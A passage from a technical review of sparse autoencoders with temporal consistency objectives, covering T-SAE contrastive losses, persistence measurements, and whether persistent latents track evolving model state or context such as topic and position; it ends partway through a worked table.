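# Temporal consistency objectives in sparse autoencoders: do they recover model state or context features?

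## What does it mean for a learned feature to persist across tokens?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every token, each layer produces a vector called the hidden state. The studies of persistence described here mostly take this vector from the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. The vector has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small models used often in this literature. A single entry rarely means anything a person could name, because the model spreads each piece of information over many entries and uses each entry to represent many pieces.

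A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active units from a dictionary of thousands. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable latents from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) trained early SAEs on the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

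These SAEs handle one token at a time. Since late 2025, several groups have changed the design so that some latents persist, staying active or nearly constant over a stretch of text. One way to do this is to add a consistency objective, a training term that rewards latents for having similar activations at different tokens of the same text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Temporal SAE (T-SAE), which applies such a term to adjacent tokens, and suggests that its latents might in future serve as "state" trackers. But a latent can persist either because the text stays on one subject or because the model is retaining a fact it will need, and only in the second case would the latent be tracking state.

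### How an SAE rebuilds a hidden state

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into activations $f(x)$, one number per latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns the activations back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the hidden state:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and enforces sparsity, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, so the decoder simply adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

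$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) for $S$. The later TopK design has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token. With $k = 20$, for example, at most 20 latents from a dictionary of 16,000 can contribute to each reconstruction.

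For example, the hidden state at the word "key" in a children's story might be $x = (3.1,\ 0.6,\ 1.9,\ 1.6)$. In this example, the dictionary has eight latents, three of which are active, and the offset is zero.

| Latent | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "key" | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| object of a verb | 2 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| children's story | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |

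The contributions add up to $(3,\ 0.6,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$. The reconstruction error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which is tiny compared with the squared length of the hidden state, about 16. Cutting the budget to two removes the weakest latent, "children's story", and raises the error to 0.86. The hidden state has not changed and still contains the component for the kind of text, but that component is missing from the list of latents that a person would read.

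Using the same number of latents for every token is wasteful, since some hidden states hold much less information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore sets the total for a whole batch. With $n$ tokens in the batch, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. In one of the paper's trained SAEs, the number per token ranged from one to more than 80, and it was low for the marker that opens a text, where the hidden state carries little information. Outside training there is no batch to rank activations across, so the SAE keeps those above a fixed threshold estimated from earlier batches. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average sparsity.

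**Matryoshka.** Large dictionaries have a different defect. Sparsity makes it cheaper to spend one specific latent than a general one plus a specific one, so general latents break up or develop gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, show a case from a small model of children's stories: an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily", but in an SAE with 1,000 latents its counterpart no longer responded to "Lily", because a latent for that name alone had taken the case over. Their remedy is a set of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then the first $m_2$ must do so, and so on up to the full size, and the loss is the sum of the errors:

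$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{0:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{0:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The earliest latents must reconstruct every input with few others available, which pushes them towards broad concepts but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. A broad latent need not persist across tokens. For example, a latent for all female words is general, but it still switches on and off with the words. Studies of persistence commonly use a two-level Matryoshka SAE as their baseline, with 20% of the latents in the inner level. The T-SAE adds a consistency objective to a two-level Matryoshka SAE.

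### Why neighbouring tokens do not matter to a standard SAE

The hidden state at the tenth token already contains information from the first nine, brought in by attention (the mechanism that copies information between positions). A standard SAE can therefore have a latent for the subject of a passage that is active at every token of it, but its training objective doesn't specifically reward consistency across tokens. The encoder receives one hidden state at a time, and the training loss is a sum of per-token terms, so shuffling the hidden states in the training set leaves the sum unchanged. Even BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active latents across the tokens in a batch, ignores which tokens were neighbours.

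Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, state this formally. They read the SAE loss as a statistical estimate, in which the sparsity penalty plays the part of a prior belief about the latents. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, the prior multiplies:

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ stands for all the activations at token $t$. Under such a prior, the latents at one token carry no information about the latents at the next. Hidden states behave quite differently. In the same study, combinations of the preceding 500 hidden states accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. (Five hundred vectors will fit part of almost any target, so the figure needs the baseline that the study plots beside it.)

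They also prove that a tight budget causes switching. Suppose that hidden states near some point vary in at least as many independent directions as the budget allows active latents. Then even an SAE with low reconstruction error must assign different sets of latents to some pairs of very close points. The set of active latents can change abruptly even when the hidden states change smoothly over a passage.

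One critic argued in 2024 that interpretable features usually belong to regions of text, such as phrases or passages, while an SAE is penalized for an active latent at every token. The latent is therefore active only at tokens where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. Its top examples can all share an obvious subject even though it fires at tokens that seem arbitrary within each text, and a label such as "texts about AI agency" hides this scatter. The critic suspected this from looking at published latents but did not measure it, and framed the argument in terms of the L1 penalty. The toy example above shows the same effect when the number of active latents is fixed, so that a weak latent can be active only by taking another latent's place.

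Bhalla and colleagues also complain that SAE latents are too often about single words. Their examples include latents described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" and "Sentence endings or periods". They searched the latent descriptions of a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and list 58 latents connected with the word "the". That is a lot of duplication, but they searched for only one word in a dictionary of more than 32,000 latents, so the result doesn't show how common word-bound latents are. Their own T-SAE also has a latent described as "the word the".

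In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that between 35% and 45% of latents in a widely used SAE for GPT-2 Small mostly reconstruct common single tokens. Their explanation, which does not involve neighbouring tokens, is that common words and short phrases dominate the training data, and a hidden state resembles the one its last token would produce with no context. Learning common tokens is therefore the quickest way to reduce reconstruction error. They gave the SAE a lookup table with one stored vector per token, so the latents only had to account for the rest. Fewer than 5% of the new SAEs' latents responded to any single token presented alone, even though the encoder still processed each token separately. A shortage of context-level latents therefore does not by itself prove that SAEs need a reward for persistence.

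The scatter may also be partly real. A model need not write the subject of a passage equally strongly into every hidden state, since later layers can retrieve it by attention. Bhalla and colleagues consider the broader idea that language models lack deep semantic structure, and judge it less plausible than a fault in the method. That seems right, but a model can represent the subject well and still represent it unevenly. A perfectly smooth latent would then vary less across tokens than the model's own representation.

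### One story and four signals that persist

Take a very short story, and count each word and punctuation mark as one token:

*Mia put the key in the kitchen. Then she moved it to the attic. She ate in the garden. Now she needs the key, so she goes to the …*

Suppose a text comes from a collection of children's stories, and its next word should be "attic". Four things about the text persist from token to token.

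| Position | Tokens | Topic | Source | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Mia put the key in the | home life | children's stories | not yet stated |
| 7–14 | kitchen . Then she moved it to the | home life | children's stories | kitchen |
| 15–22 | attic . She ate in the garden . | home life | children's stories | attic |
| 23–33 | Now she needs the key , so she goes to the | home life | children's stories | attic |

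The 33 tokens form 32 adjacent pairs. Topic and source match in all 32, though the table doesn't account for the few words a model reading from left to right would need to work them out. Position rises by one at each step, so neighbouring values are always close, and a coarse version ("first half" or "second half") matches in 31 pairs. The key's location matches in 30, changing only at "kitchen" and "attic". Judged only by steadiness, these signals are almost indistinguishable, and the key's location, the one that requires following the story, ranks last.

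A *context feature* is a latent whose value depends largely on the topic, the source or document, or the token's position. Bhalla and colleagues illustrate persistence with a sentence about photosynthesis, where a latent for "discussion of plant biology" stays on throughout. That latent is a context feature by this definition. An *evolving state* is information that the model updates within a document, keeps for many tokens and uses later. A key's location, for example, qualifies if the model does all three. Earlier evidence that language models track changing facts about the things a text mentions makes it reasonable to look for latents that carry those facts.

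The requirement to update rules out a signal that stays constant through the document. The update must also depend on what the text reports, which rules out position, since it would run from 1 to 33 whatever Mia did. Replacing "attic" with "cellar" at token 15 changes the key's location but leaves topic, source and position the same. A latent that follows the key should differ between the two versions from that token on.

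Some latents that don't track the key's location would also pass that comparison. A latent for the last place mentioned would distinguish attic from cellar and hold its value for several tokens, but at token 21 it would switch to "garden" even though the key hasn't moved. A latent for "this text has mentioned an attic" would stay active after the garden is mentioned, and would fail only if Mia moved the key again.

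Later use is a separate requirement because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model does. If the key's location is part of the model's working state, changing the stored location from attic to kitchen just before the last word should make "kitchen" a more likely continuation. If the change has no effect, the latent may accurately record the location without the model using it.

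The boundary between model state and context is not sharp, mostly because of topic. Models also use topic to predict what comes next. After "key" in an article on music, "of D minor" is a sensible continuation, but in the story about Mia it is not. Topic can also change. A long conversation may pass from cookery to tax, and the model then has to update its estimate of the subject, keep it and use it, which is all the definition of an evolving state requires. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) lists "current topic, style or task state" together as things a model carries across a sequence, which is a fair description of a model in the middle of a conversation. The distinction is easiest to apply where topic, source and position can stay fixed while the facts change, as when Mia takes the key upstairs.

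## How does a training loss reward latents for agreeing across neighbouring tokens?

The T-SAE adds a term to the Matryoshka loss that is low when the high-level latents at a token resemble those at the previous token and differ from those in other text. Bhalla and colleagues base the design on a simple model of how a speaker produces language, in which each word depends partly on high-level variables, such as the speaker's intent, and partly on low-level ones, such as a noun's grammatical gender. They assume that the high-level variables stay constant through a text and alone determine most of the hidden state, with the low-level ones determining the rest. The T-SAE's dictionary is therefore divided into a high-level and a low-level group of latents.

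The 2025 workshop paper *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability* presented an earlier form of the idea. It also proposed a model of how text arises and used it to train "Temporal SAEs". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use "consistency" in a different sense. Their loss discourages spreading one concept over several latents with similar directions across a batch of samples, and it does not depend on which tokens are neighbours.

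### Loading, encoding and reconstructing a pair

The T-SAE trains on pairs of hidden states collected from a language model. Each pair contains the current token's state, $x_t$, and the preceding token's state, $x_{t-1}$. In the story about Mia, "the key" gives one pair and "key in" gives the next. The training program shuffles the pairs without splitting them, then draws a batch of $N$ pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues shuffle the token pairs to get variety within each batch. The contrastive loss depends on this variety because it pushes each token's latents away from those in every other pair in the batch. Without shuffling, the pairs "the key" and "key in" would often fall in the same batch, and the loss would push the latents at "key" in one pair away from the identical latents in the other.

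The encoder processes both members of the pair as in any BatchTopK SAE. The first $h$ of the $m$ latents form the high-level group, and $z_t = f_{0:h}(x_t)$ holds their activations at the current token. The other $m - h$ latents form the low-level group. BatchTopK selects the active latents from both groups together, so neither group is guaranteed a fixed number.

The decoder then reconstructs the current hidden state twice, once from the high-level group and once from the whole dictionary:

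$$\mathcal{L}_H = \lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}}^{0:h} z_t - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}} f(x_t) - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2$$

The superscript $0{:}h$ selects the directions of the high-level latents. (The published formulas add the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the error instead of subtracting it, which is evidently a slip.) Despite its subscript, $\mathcal{L}_L$ measures the error of all the latents together. The low-level group therefore only has to reconstruct what the high-level group leaves out, and no term rewards or penalizes it for changing from token to token. The sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{matr}} = \mathcal{L}_H + \mathcal{L}_L$ is the two-level Matryoshka loss, which does not include the preceding token.

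The default dictionary has about 16,000 latents, 20% of them high-level, and an average of $k = 20$ are active at each token. Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They chose these settings so they could compare T-SAEs with SAEs already on Neuronpedia, a public website for examining SAE latents.

### Finding the right neighbour

The contrastive loss measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

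$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose that a high-level group has three latents, with activations $(2, 1, 0)$ at the current token and $(2, 0, 1)$ at the preceding one. Their cosine similarity is $4/5 = 0.8$, which is high because the strongest latent stays the same while the two weaker ones swap values. The loss compares the whole group, so an individual high-level latent can turn on or off between tokens and add little to the loss if stronger latents change little.

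Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the current token of pair $i$ and the preceding token of pair $j$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

This is a symmetric form of InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss. For each current token, the left-hand sum measures how well its own predecessor stands out among all $N$ preceding tokens in the batch. The right-hand sum starts from each preceding token and does the same for its successor.

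For a batch of three pairs, let each matching similarity be 0.8 and every other similarity 0.1:

| Current token from | Preceding token from the story | From a recipe | From a tax guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| the story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a recipe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a tax guide | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Going from current to preceding tokens, each row gives

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8} + 2e^{0.1}} = -\log \frac{2.23}{4.44} \approx 0.69$$

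The correct neighbour gets a probability of about one half. If all the similarities were equal, it would get one third, and the loss would be at chance level, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The columns of this table give the same loss as the rows, so the two directions add up to 1.38, compared with 2.20 at chance.

Training lowers this loss by changing the activations. In the three-latent example, the slopes of the similarity with respect to the current token's activations are $(0.08,\ -0.16,\ 0.2)$, so training will strengthen the latent that both tokens share and weaken the one that only the current token has. The third slope is also positive, but that latent is inactive at the current token, and no gradient passes through an activation that BatchTopK has set to zero. The contrastive loss can activate an inactive latent only indirectly, by changing the encoder's weights.

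The complete loss for a batch is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{matr}}(x_t^{(i)}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

with $\alpha = 1.0$ by default. Taken literally, this formula sums the reconstruction error over the batch but averages the contrastive loss, so doubling the batch would halve the relative weight of the contrastive part. A program that averages both would apply far more pressure towards consistency at the same $\alpha$.

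### How far the loss can fall

In most neural networks, vectors can point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. SAE activations are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two SAE activation vectors lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 when they share no active latents. Bhalla and colleagues point this out in an appendix and suggest that another form of the loss may suit SAEs better.

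The limit matters more in a large batch. With 2,048 pairs, chance is $\log 2048 \approx 7.62$ in each direction. The best possible case has every matching similarity at 1 and every other at 0, and even then the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 2047} \approx 6.63$$

This improves the loss by about one nat (the unit of a natural logarithm). Even in this ideal case, the correct neighbour's probability is only about 0.13%, because each of the 2,047 wrong candidates has more than a third of the correct one's weight.

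Contrastive losses commonly include a temperature $\tau$, a small number that divides every similarity before the exponential. The published T-SAE loss has no temperature. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained their own version with $\tau = 0.1$, which stretches the range of the similarities from 0–1 to 0–10.

| Pairs in batch | Temperature | Loss at chance | Lowest possible loss |
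|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | none | 7.62 | 6.63 |
| 2,048 | 0.1 | 7.62 | 0.09 |

A high final value doesn't mean that the untempered loss is ineffective, since training responds to slopes. For small similarities, $e^{s} \approx 1 + s$ and $\log(1 + u) \approx u$, which turns the loss for one pair in one direction into

$$-s_{ii} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}} \;\approx\; \log N - s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{ij}$$

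Bhalla and colleagues propose a linear loss of this kind for future work because it might fit the geometry of SAE activations and train faster. (Their printed version contains an extra constant, which would not affect training.) In the three-pair example it gives $1.10 - 0.8 + 0.33 = 0.63$, close to the exact 0.69. For similarities between 0 and 1, the linear and published losses differ by at most 0.125, by Hoeffding's lemma. The published loss is therefore already nearly linear, and it rewards the matching similarity minus the average similarity across the batch.

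As a result, with 2,048 pairs and no temperature, the reward for making a matching pair more similar stays within 0.2% of its full strength, however similar the pair already is. With a temperature of 0.1, the reward starts ten times as strong, then falls once the correct neighbour is clearly more similar than the other candidates. The temperature also concentrates the loss on the wrong candidates that are hardest to tell from the right one. At $\tau = 0.1$, a wrong candidate with similarity 0.6 counts about 148 times as much as one with similarity 0.1, compared with about 1.6 times as much without a temperature.

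Because of these choices, "T-SAE" means slightly different things in different studies. Wang and colleagues average the two directions of the contrastive loss instead of adding them. They also give the full reconstruction a weight of 0.8 and the high-level one 0.2, then halve the total. Luo and colleagues use the same weights in the T-SAEs they trained for comparison, on the same models and layers as the original. The published T-SAE loss weights the two reconstructions equally, so the later weights may come from the released code. The unequal weights reduce the demand on the high-level group to reconstruct the hidden state by itself, and results from one version may not carry over to another.

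The same trade-off arises in video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the T-SAE loss to patches at successive moments and, in one variant, also to adjacent patches within a frame. According to the paper, the contrastive and reconstruction losses compete for a limited number of active latents, so more consistency can reduce reconstruction accuracy, and the contrastive weight and temperature control the balance.

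### What the other pairs prevent

The contrastive loss rewards the current token's high-level latents for matching the preceding token's and for differing from those in the batch's other pairs, known as negatives. Without negatives, the SAE could minimise the loss by keeping every high-level latent constant. When negatives are included, constant latents make every similarity equal 1, so the right neighbour looks the same as the wrong ones and the loss stays at chance. Having to match within pairs and differ between them also encourages the SAE to use more of the high-level group.

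Bhalla and colleagues tested a version without negatives. It replaces the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the squared difference, averaged over the batch:

$$\ell_i = \alpha\,\lVert z_t^{(i)} - z_{t-1}^{(i)} \rVert_2^2$$

This penalty reaches its minimum of zero if the latents are constant or the high-level group is switched off. Shrinking the activations also lowers it. For activations $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, the squared difference is 2, and halving every activation cuts it to 0.5 while leaving the cosine similarity at 0.8. The reconstruction loss discourages a complete collapse, because constant latents can reproduce only one fixed vector, but with this penalty it is the only term that does.

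Their other variant keeps the contrastive loss but pairs each token with a randomly chosen earlier one, $x_{t-r}$, instead of the one immediately before it. The method as described allows any earlier token in the text, but the experiment kept $r$ below 25. In Mia's story, the last token could then be paired with one as far back as token 9, when the key was still in the kitchen. A single change in the text separates only one pair of adjacent tokens, but it separates up to $r$ pairs of tokens that are $r$ apart. The variant therefore rewards similarity over longer stretches, and Bhalla and colleagues present it as a way to encourage long-range consistency.

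### The cost in memory

Each batch must also include the hidden states of the preceding tokens, so fewer pairs fit in the same memory. Latent activations take up most of the extra memory. With 2,048 pairs and 16,384 latents, the preceding tokens add about 34 million activations before BatchTopK discards most of them, while the table of similarities between pairs has only about 4 million entries. A smaller batch uses less memory but leaves fewer negatives for each pair.

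Pairing also complicates comparisons with other SAEs. Luo and colleagues matched their designs by giving each about 2,048 activation tokens per training step for 244,140 steps. If both members of a pair count towards that total, the T-SAE was trained on about 1,024 pairs per step. Under the published loss, which reconstructs only the current token, it would then have reconstructed about half as many tokens as a standard SAE.

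Bhalla and colleagues split the dictionary into only two groups, one that should persist and one that need not. They suggest that further groups could correspond to information at the scale of a book, a paragraph, a sentence and a token, though each additional split would increase the memory and computation needed for training.

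## Which slowly changing signals does a language model carry?

A contrastive loss can only favour signals that the hidden states already contain. Some of these signals change slowly even without the loss. Luo and colleagues measured how slowly they change using BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which have no consistency objective, on the same models and layers as the original T-SAEs. The text came from the Pile, an English corpus drawn from 22 sources, including academic papers, books, code and web pages.

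### Persistence without a consistency objective

The measure starts from tokens where a latent is active and follows the hidden state onwards. Let $d_j$ be the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length one, and let $p_j(t) = d_j \cdot x_t$ be the component of the hidden state along it. The empirical persistence of the latent after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t+\tau) \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t) \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t)\,]}$$

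The denominator is the amount by which the component exceeds its average when the latent is active. The numerator is the excess that remains $\tau$ tokens later. Suppose the component averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the latent is active, and 3 at positions 16 tokens later. Then $R_j(16) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$, so half of the rise remains. The latent need not be active at the later token, so the measure can detect a signal that is still in the hidden state but too weak for the latent to be selected as active.

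Luo and colleagues computed $R_j(\tau)$ at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, excluding latents that were active fewer than 256 times. They compared natural documents with a shuffled control made by joining sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. Shuffling keeps each sentence coherent but makes the document as a whole incoherent.

In both kinds of text, the median persistence fell with lag roughly as a power law, $R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ was much larger in the shuffled text.

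| Text | Exponent $\beta$ | Left after each doubling of the lag | Left at lag 64, relative to lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | about 0.32 | 80% | 26% |
| Shuffled | 0.87 to 0.92 | 53% to 55% | 2.2% to 2.7% |

At lag 64, the share of initial persistence that remained was ten to twelve times as large in natural text as in shuffled text. Persistence in natural text was still clearly above zero at lag 512, long after it had dropped to about zero in shuffled text.

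Most of the long persistence therefore depends on the continuity of the document. Position alone cannot explain the gap, because token positions increase the same way in both kinds of text. But the control can't separate topic from state. If a sentence about tax law follows "Mia put the key in the kitchen", the topic and the source change at the same point that the key's location stops mattering.

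Topic alone would be enough to produce long persistence. Suppose one document in ten is about music, and the component along a "music" latent is 2 at ordinary tokens in those documents, 5 at the few tokens where the latent is active, and 0 in all other documents. The overall average is then about 0.2, and $R_j(\tau)$ is about $(2 - 0.2)/(5 - 0.2) \approx 0.38$ at every lag, even though the model has updated nothing along the way. Because the baseline is an average over all documents, a fixed difference between documents counts as persistence.

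Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier activations help to reconstruct later hidden states. Their context correction adds a weighted copy of the activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the ordinary reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,\big(w_\tau \odot f(x_{t-\tau})\big)$$

The vector $w_\tau$ holds one weight per latent, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so each latent can contribute only along its own direction. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the effect on 100 others. At lag 1, the correction removed 0.89% of the reconstruction error for the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia and 0.61% for the Matryoshka SAE. At lag 32, the figures were 0.22% and 0.13%. On Gemma, the correction removed about 0.40% of the error for both SAEs at lag 1 and about 0.02% at lag 16.

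These gains are very small. The BatchTopK SAE on Pythia already explains about 94% of the variance, so 0.89% of what remains is roughly 0.05% of the total. The past could still matter a lot to the model, because attention has already brought earlier information into the current hidden state, where the SAE can encode it, and the correction can only supply what the SAE missed. The gain likely comes partly from weak latents that fall outside the budget, like "children's story" in the toy example, since a little of a latent's previous activation would make up for its absence. The fitted weights are consistent with this. Between 76% and 91% of them were positive at lag 1, and they averaged 0.07 to 0.09, so the correction typically carried forward less than a tenth of the earlier activation.

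The control for this experiment was easier to pass than the one for $R_j(\tau)$. It used activations from the shuffled corpus to correct the reconstruction of natural text, and the result was slightly worse than with no correction. This rules out the added parameters alone as the source of the gain. But the shuffled activations came from text unrelated to the target, so the comparison does not separate the lag-1 gain due to the document from the gain due to the same phrase or sentence.

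### How hidden states change along a text

Lubana and colleagues looked for temporal structure in the hidden states themselves, without an SAE, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated how many dimensions the hidden states occupy at each position. For position $t$, they took the hidden states of $M$ different texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

$$d_t = \left( \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2 \right)^{-1}$$

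The estimated number of dimensions is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine similarity between hidden states from different texts. An average of 0.05, for example, gives an estimate of 20 dimensions, the same as for hidden states spread evenly over 20 perpendicular directions. The estimate rose steadily with position in both models, but stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues randomly reordered the positions within each text.

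They conclude that hidden states become denser as a text goes on, so an SAE would need more latents to explain later tokens than earlier ones. That may be true, but the measure compares different texts and does not count the concepts inside one hidden state. For example, hidden states might contain only the subject of the text, with fifty equally common subjects that each have their own perpendicular direction. At the first token, when the subject is still unknown, all the hidden states are alike and the measure is 1. Once every subject is clear, the measure is about 50, although one latent is still enough to explain each hidden state. A model that gradually identifies a text's subject could therefore produce the same growth, with or without an evolving state.

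Lubana and colleagues next compared each hidden state with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary signal, one whose statistics are the same everywhere, the average similarity would depend only on the distance between the tokens. In both models, it also depended on where the tokens were in the text. The stationary signal they plot for comparison is flat because they made it by averaging the similarities at each distance, so it only illustrates what stationarity would look like. A component that encodes position could produce the observed pattern just as well as accumulating information.

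Their best-known result, given earlier, is that the preceding 500 hidden states account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. By chance, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, and about 12% in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The fair baseline is higher, because hidden states from unrelated texts also share directions. The method uses the current hidden state to choose the best combination of preceding ones, so the 80% measures overlap, not prediction. The variance is taken across texts, so anything that is constant within a text but differs between texts, such as its subject, adds to the explained share.

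### Position

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents were training artifacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took all latents active on more than 10% of tokens, removed their directions from the hidden states, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the hidden states.

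One of these signals is position in the text. Sun and colleagues measured the hidden state's component along each dense latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, then computed its rank correlation with the distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They classed a latent as tracking position if the absolute correlation exceeded 0.4. Latents that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model, but those that track distance from the last newline or full stop were prominent only before layer 10.

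The T-SAE for Gemma-2-2B reads layer 12, so the position signal most readily available to it is the slowest of the three, the distance from the start of the text. This distance never resets, whereas the distance from the last full stop returns to zero every few words. The sentence and paragraph signals are less clearly context features, because they respond to what the text contains. The paragraph latents ignored newlines that Sun and colleagues had added only as formatting, which suggests that they follow real paragraph breaks. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs such information, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the position latents.

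In GPT-2 Small, even the average activation of all SAE latents varies with token position. One researcher trained TopK SAEs on each of the model's 12 layers and found that this average rises and falls about twice over the 1,024 positions in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token at the input. When the researcher set these vectors to zero or shuffled them, the pattern disappeared. Newer models, including Pythia and Gemma-2, have no such vectors and encode position in attention instead, so their position signals may be weaker.

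### Topic and document

A simple way to compare position with content is to average. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains after subtracting all three.

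The position parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, that spans about 9 to 13 dimensions in the large pretrained models Song and Zhong examined. Their strength varies widely between models. Song and Zhong measured it by dividing the strength of the strongest direction among the position parts by that of the strongest direction among the hidden states after subtracting $\mu$. On web text, this ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.84 for GPT-2, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. On Wikipedia articles, it was 0.07 for Llama 2. Pythia and Gemma-2 treat position similarly to Llama 2, which suggests that their ratios are similar too. If so, position is a real but fairly small part of their hidden states.

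The context parts form clusters. Song and Zhong drew passages from a few documents and compared the context parts of each pair of passages. For GPT-2 on web text, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them, and for Llama 2 it was 0.43 and 0.17. The separation was much weaker for Llama 2 on Wikipedia, at 0.60 within clusters and 0.47 between them. Song and Zhong describe the clusters as corresponding to documents or topics. Because each document had its own subject, these results don't show whether the passages cluster by document or by topic. A writer's style or a website's layout would also produce clusters.

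They also report that position and context are nearly perpendicular, which would let an SAE give them separate latents. This claim fits GPT-2 better than Llama 2. The average cosine similarity was about 0.05 for GPT-2, below the roughly 0.1 they give for random vectors, but between 0.19 and 0.32 for Llama 2, depending on the text.

An evolving state would mostly end up in the residual. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is −1 while a key is in the kitchen and +1 while it is in the attic. Mia carries the key up to the attic in one story and down to the kitchen in another.

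| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Context average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key goes upstairs | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Key goes downstairs | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
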